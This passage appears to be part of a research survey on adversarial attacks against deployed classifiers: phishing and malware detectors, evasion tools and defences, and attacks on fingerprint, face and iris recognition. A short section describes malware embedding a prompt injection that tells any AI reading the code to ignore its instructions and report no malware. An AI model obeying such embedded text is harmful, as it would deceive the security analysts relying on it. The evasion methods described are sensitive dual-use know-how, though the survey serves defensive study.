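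The defence worked far better for GPT-5 on the imitation pages than on the real ones, although the two tests used different mixes of messages. It also raised Gemma 3's false positive rate on 250 little-known legitimate sites from 6.5% to 25.2%, while GPT-5's stayed near 1%. All four models date from 2025.

### The 9,000 pages of July 2022

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked at what criminals do outside research experiments like those above. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. The search dates from 2022, and the database only includes attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

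They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this type works. The detector compares each page with the brands it protects and calculates its confidence that the page imitates one of them. It blocks the page if the confidence is high and lets it through if the confidence is low. It queues the pages in between for human analysts, because blocking them automatically would cause too many false alarms.

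In July 2022, the company's detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority resembled nothing in its training data, and Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted. They studied a small sample of the remaining pages by hand and released screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The tricks included writing the impersonated company's name in a different style and stretching its logo. They note that criminals have known such techniques for decades, and they found no evidence that attackers had computed gradients.

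This result is less surprising given how the company collected the pages. The queue holds pages that the detector could not classify confidently. If a criminal had used an algorithm to push a page well past the threshold, the detector would have recorded low confidence that it was phishing and let it through, so the page would never have reached the queue. Biggio and Roli expect a capable attacker to leave that kind of margin.

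Crude tricks can also fail to fool visitors. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about, without mentioning phishing. Most of the pages supplied by the company behind the detector were poorly made, and participants easily recognised some of the poorly made ones they were shown. But the best pages deceived most participants, including IT experts.

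### Evidence from other detectors and companies

For each of six detectors, Ji and colleagues examined 1,000 phishing pages it had missed. Of Phishpedia's 1,000 misses, 194 had outdated logos, 157 had a changed logo background and 88 had no logo. These counts don't show whether the attackers were trying to evade detection. A criminal may use an old logo because it came with an old copy of the page, and few criminals would have had a reason to target these research models.

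Another 264 of Phishpedia's misses had logos that looked like the real ones. Ji and colleagues examined 206 of these and found that 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. They suggest that some attackers may be deliberately adjusting logos to stay just under the threshold. The scores are weak evidence of this, because every missed logo scores below the threshold, and a slightly imperfect copy would score close to it anyway.

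Criminals can also hide a phishing page from the classifier by cloaking, which shows a harmless page to visitors that look like security scanners and the phishing page to everyone else. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies and were reported by employees over ten months. The researchers had to build a special crawler to get past the cloaking. An earlier study, *PhishTime*, found that some cloaking scripts could keep a site off browser blocklists entirely.

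### The MLSEC contest

In the 2021 MLSEC anti-phishing contest, teams altered phishing pages to get them past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608. Apruzzese and colleagues found that both teams had relied only on their knowledge of phishing pages and detectors.

The contest rewarded teams for using fewer queries. The winning team was the last to submit its solution, and the third-placed team was the first. A criminal whose phishing site may soon be blocklisted might prefer to save time instead. Researchers who count only queries would miss this, and Apruzzese and colleagues argue that they should also count human effort.

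Relying on expertise also worked well in the following year's contest, where teams faced eight detectors that read page code. Gao (2024) describes a third-place entry that changed the code of phishing pages while preserving how they looked. The contests show that skilled people can beat these detectors without using gradients. But the contestants chose to enter a security competition, and they received an answer to every query, which criminals often don't.

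### Facebook's layered spam detector

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's four-layer spam detection system. The first layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach.

A spammer must get past all four layers. The system's response also depends on several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer whose post disappears can't tell which part caught it or whether a classifier was involved. This makes score-based and label-only attacks much harder, but it protects less against changes that need no feedback, such as Yuan and colleagues' slow-loading logos.

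### Whether real attackers optimise

Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)" and call for forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples after the fact. Their field data come from one company's detector in one month. A finished page also shows little about how it was designed. For example, a font that a program selected from hundreds of candidates looks the same as one that a person selected by eye.

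The main argument for their view is economic. Criminals have little reason to optimise their attacks while a stretched logo still works. Apruzzese and colleagues also reproduce a comment that the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no common feature for defenders to find, rather than computing an adversarial example. The loan spam with invisible characters that Microsoft reported in 2026 is consistent with this argument. But the argument depends on current defences, and optimisation would become more attractive if detectors learned to handle stretched logos and unusual fonts.

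The claim is also limited to gradients, and an attacker can optimise without them, for example with the random search described in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). An attacker could also train a surrogate, as in the Proofpoint case, though security researchers carried out that attack. More recent papers have added little field evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients, but it cites earlier work led by Apruzzese rather than new data.

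Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the rarity of attacks into a rule for defenders. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy A, that a share p of its inputs are attacks, and that all of these succeed. A hardened model loses z in accuracy but handles attacks as well as any other input. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the two models do equally well when:

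z = A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, hardening is worthwhile only if the new model is at least 94.05% accurate. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build hardened models. Under their formula, though, hardening is easier to justify where attacks are common. If 20% of the pages a phishing detector examined were attacks, the hardened model could lose up to 19 percentage points of accuracy and still be the better choice. In practice the acceptable loss would be smaller, because hardening doesn't stop every attack, as McFadden and colleagues' malware experiments showed.

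## Malware detectors on Windows and Android

A malware author has less freedom than a spammer, because an altered program must still run and do its damage. Researchers have been far more careful to measure how often altered programs evade detectors than to check that those programs still work.

### Bytes, features and behaviour

A Windows program is a file with a fixed layout. Headers tell Windows how to load it, a table gives the location of each section, and the sections hold the code, data and images. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) explains that a file can also have extra bytes after the last section, which Windows ignores when it loads the program.

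Some detectors read a file's raw bytes. MalConv, a neural network from 2017, takes the file as one long sequence and learns which byte patterns are typical of malware. A malware author can change these patterns without touching the working parts of the program, by filling unused gaps in the file or adding bytes at the end. Authors can also replace instructions with equivalent ones, though a mistake there breaks the program. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* describes a further weakness in networks that read only up to a fixed length. If the malicious part of a large file lies beyond that length, the network never reads it.

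Other detectors use static features, which are extracted from a file without running it. The best-known set for Windows is EMBER, published in 2018 with data on 1.1 million files. It records each file's size, its header fields, the system functions it imports, the names and randomness of its sections, how often each byte value occurs, and statistics about the text inside. A malware author can easily add imports and text or rename sections, but removing an import the program needs is much harder. The author can also pack the program, which means compressing or encrypting it so that it unpacks itself when it runs. Packing hides most of the original code from any detector that doesn't run the file.

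Behavioural detectors run the program in an isolated machine and record which system functions it calls, or examine the machine's memory afterwards. *EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) lists the evidence that memory can contain, including running processes, loaded modules and traces of code injected into other programs. Packing doesn't hide this evidence, because the program has to unpack itself to run. An attacker can add calls that have no useful effect, but can't replace a call that writes a file with one that reads it, because that would change what the program does. Malware can also delay its damage, or stay inactive if it detects that it is running in an analysis machine.

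Running every file is slow, so static detectors, which examine files without running them, are usually applied first. Nearly all the experiments in this section tested static detectors, so the results show little about security products that also monitor what a program does.

### PDF files and MalConv

Documents were an early target because they are easy to extend. A PDF is a collection of objects, and a viewer ignores any object that nothing refers to. After their 2013 experiments, Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, a detector that scores PDF files by their content and structure. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro report in *More Is Never Less* (2026) that inserting content lowered PDFrate's scores for malicious files from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. Later attacks also deleted content, which requires more care.

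MalConv was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. In 2018, Kreuk and colleagues added or changed bytes in parts of a program that never run, using the network's gradients to choose the bytes. Attacks from 2021 changed the code itself, replacing instructions with equivalents or moving blocks of code elsewhere and linking them with jumps. Li and colleagues consider the problem largely solved, because adversarial training makes byte-reading detectors much more resistant to these attacks.

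MalGuise (2024) is harder to defend against because it changes the order in which a program's parts run. It redirects function calls through added code that has no effect of its own. When Li and colleagues tested it on MalConv at a 1% false positive rate, more than 90% of the altered malware evaded detection.

The same attack succeeded only 13% of the time against Li and colleagues' own detector, which converts each program into an image and classifies it with a network first trained on photographs. They suggest that such a network responds to the overall pattern and is insensitive to small local changes. Their test also made the attack harder, because they used only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught. This made the comparison between versions fair, but it left the files that were easiest to recognise. The detector resisted MalGuise but caught only about 70% of unaltered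 malware on average.

### Attacks on EMBER's classifier

EMBER's developers also released a classifier that combines many decision trees. They reported that it caught more than 98.2% of malware at a false positive rate below 1%, and more than 92.99% at a rate below 0.1%. Because researchers could download it and query it without limit, it became the standard target for automatic attack tools. These tools modify a malicious file, for example by adding a section or an import, and resubmit it to the classifier until it labels the file benign.

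*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) collects the published results of several tools. AMG and MAB-Malware learn by trial and error which changes to make, GAMMA combines successful changes over many generations, and MalwareTotal is newer and has a wider choice of changes.

| Tool | Evasion of EMBER's classifier | Evasion of commercial scanners |
|---|---|---|
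| AMG | 53.84% | 2.31% on average |
| GAMMA | 74.26% | 17.33% and 14.93% on two products |
| MAB-Malware | 76.52% | 32% to 48% |
| MalwareTotal | 98.67% | 92.63% and 98.52% on two products |

The figures come from different experiments on different malware, so only large differences are meaningful. All the tools except MalwareTotal did far worse against commercial scanners than against EMBER's classifier. AMG's learned strategy did worse on the scanners than random changes, which evaded them 11.65% of the time. Random changes also beat the trained version of Gym-malware, an early tool. On one malware collection, the trained version reduced the median number of scanners that flagged a file from 54 of 65 to 26, while random changes reduced it to 16. Both tools had apparently learned weaknesses of one classifier that other detectors did not share.

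Košťál and Jureček used five such tools to build a two-part collection of nearly 78,000 altered programs. They report that 98.35% of the files in the first part and 92.20% in the second evaded EMBER's classifier. These figures include malware that the classifier had missed even before it was altered. The classifier had detected only 42.1% of the originals for the first part and 73.4% for the second. Košťál and Jureček didn't test whether the altered files still worked.

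The starting rates are low partly because the classifier's training data ended in 2018. EMBER2024, a successor trained on files from 2023 and 2024, catches 94.48% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Its developers also collected 6,315 malicious files that had at first evaded every scanner on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with about 70 antivirus products. The new classifier did much worse on these files. They show that real malware often evades detection at first, but not whether its writers had studied any classifier to do so.

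### The 2019 Cylance bypass

In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber reported that it could get malware past Cylance's antivirus product, which relied on a learned model. Skylight's researchers analysed the product and found that the model was biased in favour of a particular video game. They added text from the game's files to the end of malicious programs. The text never ran, so the malware worked as before, but the product classified many of these programs as harmless.

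This is essentially Lowd and Meek's good word attack, applied to programs 14 years later. It needed no gradients and no new search for each file, because the same text worked on many kinds of malware. It also showed that a commercial detector could have the weakness researchers had found in MalConv, although the people who exploited it were again security researchers, not criminals.

### Thirty Windows detectors compared

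Published results for Windows detectors are hard to compare because each study uses its own files, thresholds and attacks. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same data and, where the design allowed it, set each threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. They tested the detectors on current files, on files collected five years later, and on malware altered by attacks of increasing strength, from changing a few bytes to injecting megabytes.

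They measured robustness in the way that Biggio and Roli recommend, as a curve instead of a single success rate. For each attack budget ε, counted in bytes inserted or replaced, they calculated:

detection rate at ε = the share of altered malware that differs from its original by at most ε bytes and is still detected

The area under this curve is the detector's robustness score. A detector that fails after a few changed bytes scores near 0, even if it is very accurate on ordinary files.

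Many of the deep networks matched the feature-based detectors on current files, but most did worse on later files and on altered ones. Ponte and colleagues conclude that features designed by experts are still the better choice, and they advise against detectors that treat programs as images, the design that Li and colleagues used. The attacks in the study by Ponte and colleagues changed or added content in the file, and results might differ for attacks aimed at the features themselves.

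### Drebin and transplanted code

An Android app is a compressed archive containing code, images and a manifest, a file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. Drebin, a detector published in 2014, extracts nine kinds of text strings from the archive, including permissions, hardware the app uses, calls to system functions, and web addresses. It represents each app as a long list with a 1 for each known string the app contains and a 0 for each one it lacks. It then scores the list with a linear classifier, which has a learned weight for each string.

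Most Android detectors in the research use these features, often with a more complex classifier. They usually keep only the 10,000 most informative strings. Herzog and colleagues found that these covered a median of only 28% of the strings in an app, and that 85% of the distinct strings in their test period had never appeared in the training year.

An evader can lower the score by adding strings with negative weights. Adding text is easy, but adding a convincing call to a system function requires working code around it. In 2017, Yang and colleagues borrowed a software engineering technique called transplantation, which takes a piece of code and everything it depends on from one app and inserts them into another. Pierazzi and colleagues used it to move code from benign apps into malware. They placed the new code behind a condition that is never true when the app runs, so a static detector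 reads the code but the phone never executes it.

In Herzog and colleagues' tests, a white-box version of this attack could insert up to 100 pieces of code from a store of 33,280. They tried it on 11 existing detectors whose scores could fall when content was added, and it evaded nine essentially every time. One of the nine was SecSVM, a version of Drebin designed to resist evasion. They set the limit of 100 pieces high as a stress test. They did not build each altered app, but calculated the results from the features each piece of code was known to add. McFadden and colleagues did the same in the experiments described earlier, so both sets of results assume the finished apps would build and run.

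### DroidBreaker and the apps that didn't work

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, tested that assumption. They reviewed ten earlier attacks that claimed to produce real Android apps and found that none of the researchers had compared how the original and altered apps behaved while running. Some had checked only that the app could be built. Most had also installed it, often for only a few samples, and several had checked that it opened without crashing. These checks don't show that the malicious part still works, because it often runs in the background without displaying anything.

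Scano and colleagues tested three of the attacks and their own attack, DroidBreaker. They ran the original and altered versions of each app on a real phone for four minutes each, using a program that pressed buttons in the same order both times. Then they checked the phone's logs for fatal errors and compared the system functions the two versions called.

| Attack | Installed | Ran without errors | Kept its behaviour |
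|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The original version of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack built only four apps out of 100 when aimed at Drebin and none when aimed at SecSVM. After one repair, it built all of them. They all installed, so a test of installation alone would have given this version a score of 100%, but none of the 50 that Scano and colleagues tested worked. The apps ran only after a second repair. It is unclear how many then kept their behaviour, because the paper's table gives 32 and its text gives 38.

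ADE produced no apps from the audit's data, so Scano and colleagues tested apps that ADE's developers had published. All of these installed, but only eight of 50 still behaved like the originals. In some cases ADE had placed text where the phone's software could not accept it, and in others it had renamed components that the app then couldn't find.

Accounting for these failures lowers the reported success rates. AdvDroidZero, a black-box attack that transplants code, evaded Drebin's classifier with 84% of apps from one dataset. After allowing for apps that no longer worked, Scano and colleagues put its success rate at 48%. The same correction reduced DroidBreaker's rate from 94% to 86%. On newer apps, AdvDroidZero's rate fell from 31% to 18% and DroidBreaker's from 96% to 88%.

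Scano and colleagues were testing competitors of their own attack, so they had reason to look hard for faults. They traced some failures in Pierazzi and colleagues' code to conflicts between versions of the Android development tools, and the attack may have worked better in its original setting. The behaviour test can also reject apps that work. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures occurred because the monitoring software could not record all the calls. But these problems can't explain apps that crashed on opening, and the finding that installation tests overstate success doesn't depend on the exact rates.

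### Why small changes worked better

Transplanted code brings many side-effect features with it. The repaired version of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack changed an average of 913.5 components per app and made the file almost 24% larger. Its calculations also underestimated the side effects, predicting an average of five changed features against Drebin when the actual average was about 21.

DroidBreaker adds or hides single items, such as one permission, one web address or one system call. In the white-box tests it changed 8.6 components per app on average and increased the file size by 0.17%. With so few changes, it can work out most of the side effects in advance. For a linear detector, the effect of a change is:

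change in score = the weights of all the features it adds − the weights of all the features it hides

If hiding one string removes a weight of 1, but the code needed to hide it adds another string with a weight of 1, the score stays the same. The evader should then choose a different change, even if it affects a feature with a smaller weight. Scano and colleagues show that evaders can usually calculate such effects beforehand for Drebin's features and small changes, although Pierazzi and colleagues had argued that they generally can't.

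DroidBreaker also attacked commercial scanners through VirusTotal, with 100 malicious apps and at most ten attempts for each. The average share of scanners that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. Part of that drop came from the new digital signature that any altered app needs, which also changes the file's fingerprint. Signing the original apps again without altering them lowered the share to 22%. The remaining drop, from 22% to 13%, is the better measure of how well the attack misled classifiers. After the attack, about nine of the 70 scanners still flagged the average app. Scanners on VirusTotal can also differ from the products people install, which may watch the app as it runs.

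### Detectors that go out of date

Concept drift can make a detector fail without any attack. In McFadden and colleagues' tests, Android detectors misclassified 63.8% of the malware from 2022.

Drift also makes the malware that detectors still catch easier to disguise. McFadden and colleagues' black-box attack succeeded 70.0% of the time on malware from the same year as the detector's training data, 89.4% on malware from two years later, and 95.4% on malware from three years later. The results also depend on how researchers define malware. The main tests counted an app as malware if at least two VirusTotal scanners had flagged it. When McFadden and colleagues required four, the detectors missed less malware, but the attack's overall success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1% because the clearer labels gave the attacker a better surrogate to practise on.

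The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the detector every month on a few hundred apps that analysts have labelled. This raised the average F1 over three years from 26.7 to 49.8, but the attack still succeeded nearly every time. McFadden and colleagues then combined monthly retraining with adversarial training in two ways.

| Treatment of the detector | Average F1 over three years | White-box attack success |
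|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly retraining | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training once, then monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly retraining with new adversarial examples | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary retraining gradually undid the effect of adversarial training, because the new data contained no adversarial examples. Adding new adversarial examples every month preserved nearly all the protection and lowered F1 by less than one point. However, the attack in this test learned its strategy at the start and never adapted to the retrained detectors. An attacker who kept learning, or who had access to new kinds of changes, would do better than 0.6%.

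### Defences from image recognition

Li and colleagues designed their Windows detector to cope with drift. Each month it trains on 500 newly labelled files and adjusts itself so that its final classifier receives similar inputs for old and new files. Because the detector treats programs as images, they could also apply DART, a form of adversarial training developed for image classifiers whose data change. DART trains the detector on images in which every pixel may change slightly.

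This defense worked against attacks of the same kind. When attackers could change each pixel's brightness by up to 2 levels out of 255, the best version reduced their success rate from 100% to 3.2%. When they could change it by up to 8 levels, they succeeded 75.9% of the time. Training against the larger changes reduced that to 12.1%, but the share of unaltered malware the detector caught also fell, from 70.3% to 57.5%.

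MalGuise, which alters real programs, still succeeded 10.2% to 15.0% of the time against the six versions trained with DART, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector. Li and colleagues explain that the image attack spreads tiny changes over the whole file, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places. A malware author couldn't use the image attack, because slightly changing every byte of a program would destroy it.

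The detection threshold also affects evasion rates. Against the weakest version of DART, attackers using the smaller pixel changes succeeded 40% of the time when the threshold was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, and 18% of the time when it was set to flag 2%. Evasion rates measured at different false positive rates are therefore not comparable.

### Classifiers whose score cannot fall

Many of the attacks above work by adding harmless content until it outweighs the malicious evidence. A monotone classifier prevents this by design, since its score can never fall when something is added. If S is the set of features in an app and A is whatever the attacker adds, then:

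score(S together with A) ≥ score(S)

The simplest way to ensure that adding features never lowers an app's malware score is to forbid negative weights. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model, and unlike adversarial training, it doesn't depend on which additions the defender anticipated. However, harmless features can no longer lower an app's score either, so the detector makes more errors on ordinary apps. In 2018, Incer and colleagues reported that their monotone malware detector caught about 13% less malware than a normal one.

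Herzog and colleagues designed their detector, MalSets, to reduce this drawback. It uses a language-processing model to turn every string in an app, including strings that never appeared in training, into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, it keeps only the highest value across all strings. It then multiplies these values by weights that can't be negative and adds up the results.

For example, suppose each list has two numbers and the highest values in a malicious app are 4 and 1. With weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 2.2. If an attacker adds a harmless string whose list is 1 and 3, the first value stays at 4, the second rises to 3, and the score goes up to 2.6. But if a weight is negative, an added string can lower the score even when the detector takes the highest values. With a second weight of −0.8, the same string would lower the score from 1.2 to −0.4.

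Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on apps from 2021 and tested it on 30 months of later apps, retraining it monthly. None of five attacks that add code evaded it. Its F1 was 38.4, compared with 23.9 for the best earlier monotone design and 30.5 for Drebin's original classifier. A version of MalSets without the restriction on weights reached 48.1, so the guarantee lowered F1 by nearly ten points.

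Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common the attacks are. When attackers altered all the malware and the detectors retrained on some of it each month, the unrestricted version's F1 fell from 48.1 to 36.7, only slightly below MalSets. It fell to 30.3 when attackers also pushed each app far enough past the threshold that analysts were unlikely to select it for labelling. The guarantee helped most against attackers who took this extra step. If few malware authors alter their apps in this way, the unrestricted version would catch more malware overall.

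DroidBreaker could also exploit a gap in MalSets, where the guarantee covers additions but not changes that hide or remove malicious features. DroidBreaker does both, for example by encrypting web addresses and disguising calls to system functions. Herzog and colleagues did not test such changes, and they describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem. Scano and colleagues' results suggest that attackers can already do this for some features, but neither team tested DroidBreaker on a monotone detector.

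Another kind of guarantee applies when the size of the change is limited, instead of its direction. Some of the detectors that Ponte and colleagues tested divide a file into chunks, classify each one separately and take a majority vote. If 15 of 20 chunks vote for malware and an attacker can change only three, at least 12 of those votes remain, so the verdict can't change. But an attacker can add new votes by adding a large amount of harmless content. Majority voting also makes it difficult to set a chosen false positive rate, because changing the threshold can invalidate the guarantee.

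### Malware that addresses language models

Security analysts now use language models to explain what suspicious programs do, so malware can carry prompt injections just as spam can. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described what it believed was the first example, an unfinished Windows program containing text that told any AI reading the code to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it found no malware.

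Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction in it. The instruction was a blunt command of a type that newer models usually resist. Koide and colleagues' phishing pages did better with false explanations, and a malware author could put a false explanation in a program. Adding such text is also among the changes least likely to break the program, because the program never has to use it.

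## Face, fingerprint and iris recognition

A person in front of a camera or fingerprint reader usually controls only what they present to the sensor, whereas spammers and malware authors create the files that a classifier reads. Lighting, angle and sensor noise affect the image the system captures, so a change that fools the classifier when made directly to a digital image may be lost when made to a physical object.

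### How biometric matching works

A biometric system first enrols a user. It records the face, finger or iris, extracts features and stores them as a template. Many fingerprint systems use minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, and record the position and direction of each one. Modern face systems use a neural network to turn a photograph into a list of numbers. When somebody later asks for access, the system extracts features from the new sample and compares them with the template:

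accept the person if similarity(new sample, template) ≥ t

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold t reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

A false match rate is an average, usually over random pairs of people, and an impostor can improve the odds of a match by choosing a victim who looks similar. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested systems that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system falsely matched demographically similar people about 11 times as often as randomly chosen ones.

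Attackers want either to impersonate someone, for example to get into a bank account, which requires a high similarity to that person's template, or to avoid recognition, which requires a low similarity to their own. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, give the example of someone avoiding recognition when entering a casino, but a shopper who objects to being tracked could have the same goal. Avoiding recognition should be easier than impersonation, since any incorrect result is enough.

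| Point of attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Presents a fake or altered trait (a presentation attack) | Access to the sensor |
| Channel behind the sensor | Feeds in false images (an injection attack) | Control of the device or connection |
| Feature extractor | Submits images designed to produce the wrong features | Knowledge of the model, or its scores |
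| Stored template | Steals it, replaces it or gradually corrupts it | Access to the database or the enrolment process |

### Gelatine fingers

Matsumoto and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, attacked the sensor with fake gelatine fingers, which misled 11 commercial readers. The fakes worked about 80% of the time, according to a news summary from the time, LinuxSecurity's *This hacker's got the gummy touch*. It also reported that the ingredients cost about $10 and that the prints could come from a drinking glass the victim had touched.

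The attack required no knowledge of the matching software, because the fake finger had the victim's ridge pattern and the readers accepted gelatine as skin. Matsumoto and colleagues noted that methods for checking whether a finger was alive had been proposed only in patents, and that manufacturers rarely disclosed how their products performed against fakes.

### Prints that match many people

A gelatine finger copies one victim's print. Phones made possible an attack that doesn't need a particular victim's print, because their small sensors record only part of a finger. A phone stores several partial prints so that it can recognise its owner however the finger lands, and it accepts a match with any of them. Partial prints from different people also look alike more often than whole prints do.

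In 2017, Roy, Memon and Ross looked for partial prints that match many people, which they called MasterPrints. They counted a print as a MasterPrint if it matched at least 4% of the others in a batch. According to NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?*, they found an average of 92 MasterPrints in every 800 partial prints, but only one in 800 full prints. Synthetic MasterPrints matched between 26% and 65% of users within five attempts, depending on how many partial prints the system stored for each user.

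Even a random print has a better chance than the false match rate suggests. Suppose that the rate is 0.1% and the phone stores 12 partial prints. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one match is:

1 − 0.999^12 ≈ 1.2%

Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, did far better than this. They trained a neural network to generate realistic fingerprint images from a list of 100 numbers. A search program then tried different lists, counted how many people each print matched, and concentrated on the most successful ones. The search needed only the matcher's outputs, not its gradients. After three days of searching, they tested the best print on people whose fingerprints had not been used in the search. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it matched 22.5% of them on VeriFinger, a commercial matcher.

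A rate of 22.5% is about 19 times the figure for a random print. To reach it with 12 independent chances, a print would have to match each stored partial print about 2.1% of the time instead of 0.1%. This is possible because the 0.1% is an average over many prints, and the search looks for an exceptional one whose ridge patterns many people share. Even before the search, the generated prints had twice the false match rate of real ones.

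The advantage shrank on matchers that the search had not used. At the same 0.1% setting, prints evolved on VeriFinger from phone-type sensor images matched 2.8% of people on one other matcher and 3.6% on another. Bontrager and colleagues describe their prints as roughly 30 times as effective as an average fingerprint on the first of these, but that figure seems to ignore the 12 chances to match that any print gets. A random print matches 1.2% of people, so the evolved prints were only two to three times as effective. A print evolved from inked fingerprints matched 23% of people on one of these two matchers, but under 1% on the other.

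A stricter threshold also helps. At a false match rate of 0.01%, the best print for VeriFinger matched only 1.1% of people, though genuine users would have had to retry more often. Both teams worked with digital images. A thief would still have to make a fake finger with the print on it and get the phone's sensor to accept it as real within the few attempts the phone allows.

### Climbing the match score

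If a system reveals its similarity scores, an attacker can build a matching image without the victim's fingerprint or photograph. The attacker makes small changes to an image and keeps each one that raises the score. Researchers call this hill-climbing, an early form of score-based attack.

*On the vulnerability of face verification systems to hill-climbing attacks* tested a hill-climbing attack that starts from the statistics of other people's faces and adapts them to the victim. The attack broke into more than 85% of the targeted accounts on two systems. One system described each face as a mixture of standard face patterns, and the other compared faces part by part. Both designs are older than today's neural networks.

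An image built by repeatedly querying a face recognition system can resemble the person it imitates. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) therefore treats recovering someone's biometric trait through queries as a privacy violation as well as a way to gain access. A person whose face has leaked can't change it as they would a password.

The attack can take tens of thousands of comparisons, so limiting the number of attempts makes it much harder, as does hiding the scores. Rounding the scores isn't enough, because the attacker can degrade one part of the image until the score is just below the next rounding step, and then see which changes elsewhere push it over. The attacker also needs a way to submit digital images, which someone at a locked door doesn't have.

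### Printed eyeglasses

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, looked for something a person could wear to fool face recognition without attracting attention. They first used a gradient attack to change every pixel of the face in a digital photograph. It succeeded every time, with an average change of 1.7 units per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, so printing would have destroyed the change.

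They therefore confined the attack to a pair of eyeglass frames and allowed it to use strong colours. For impersonation, they chose the colours by solving:

minimise [how far the network is from naming the target, summed over many photos of the wearer] + a × [abrupt colour changes in the frames] + b × [colours the printer can't produce]

Using many photos made the pattern work across small changes in pose and expression. The other two terms favoured patterns that a printer could reproduce and a camera could record. At each step, the program also shifted and rotated the frames slightly, because glasses move when worn. Printing one pair of glasses cost about 22 cents.

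Three of the researchers wore the frames to test two neural networks they had trained to recognise their faces, one among 10 people and the other among 143. Without the frames, both networks recognised all three wearers in every photo. With frames designed to avoid recognition, the wearers went unrecognised in 80% to 100% of photos. The 80% came from a man who needed larger frames, possibly because he was the only researcher in that network's training data who wore glasses.

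Impersonation was less reliable. Each wearer tried to pass as two randomly chosen people. Four of the six attempts succeeded in 88% to 100% of photos, including one in which a man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich. The other two succeeded in about 16%. When the network also had to reach a minimum confidence, two attempts still succeeded every time, two fell to 75% and 48%, and the two weakest failed completely. A confidence threshold is a partial defence against impersonation, but it gives no protection against people who want to avoid being recognised.

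The conditions favoured the attackers, who knew everything about the networks, stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and worked in a room without outside windows. Sharif and colleagues considered these conditions realistic for access control inside a building, but the results are a poor guide to how well the attacks would work against surveillance cameras in a street.

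### Later attacks on faces

Researchers have since tried patterned stickers on hats, patterned face masks and light projected onto the face. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), a follow-up to the eyeglasses attack, shows how an attacker can build practical requirements such as inconspicuousness into the search. In *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023), Cohen and Sharif designed physical attacks for near-infrared cameras, which are common in access control. Many people had thought these cameras were safer because infrared images vary less than colour ones.

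Checks for photographs and masks may not stop such attacks, since the wearer is a live person. A guard can ask people to remove their glasses or hats, but this is harder to enforce at an unattended camera.

### Iris images that no camera sees

An iris system typically photographs the eye in near-infrared light and converts the texture of the iris into a string of bits. It compares two such codes by counting how many bits differ:

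distance = number of differing bits ÷ number of bits compared

Iris codes from different eyes differ in about half their bits, so the system accepts a pair only if the fraction of differing bits is well below 0.5. With 2,000-bit codes and a limit of 0.32, for example, up to 640 bits may differ. An impersonator would have to match about 360 more bits than expected by chance.

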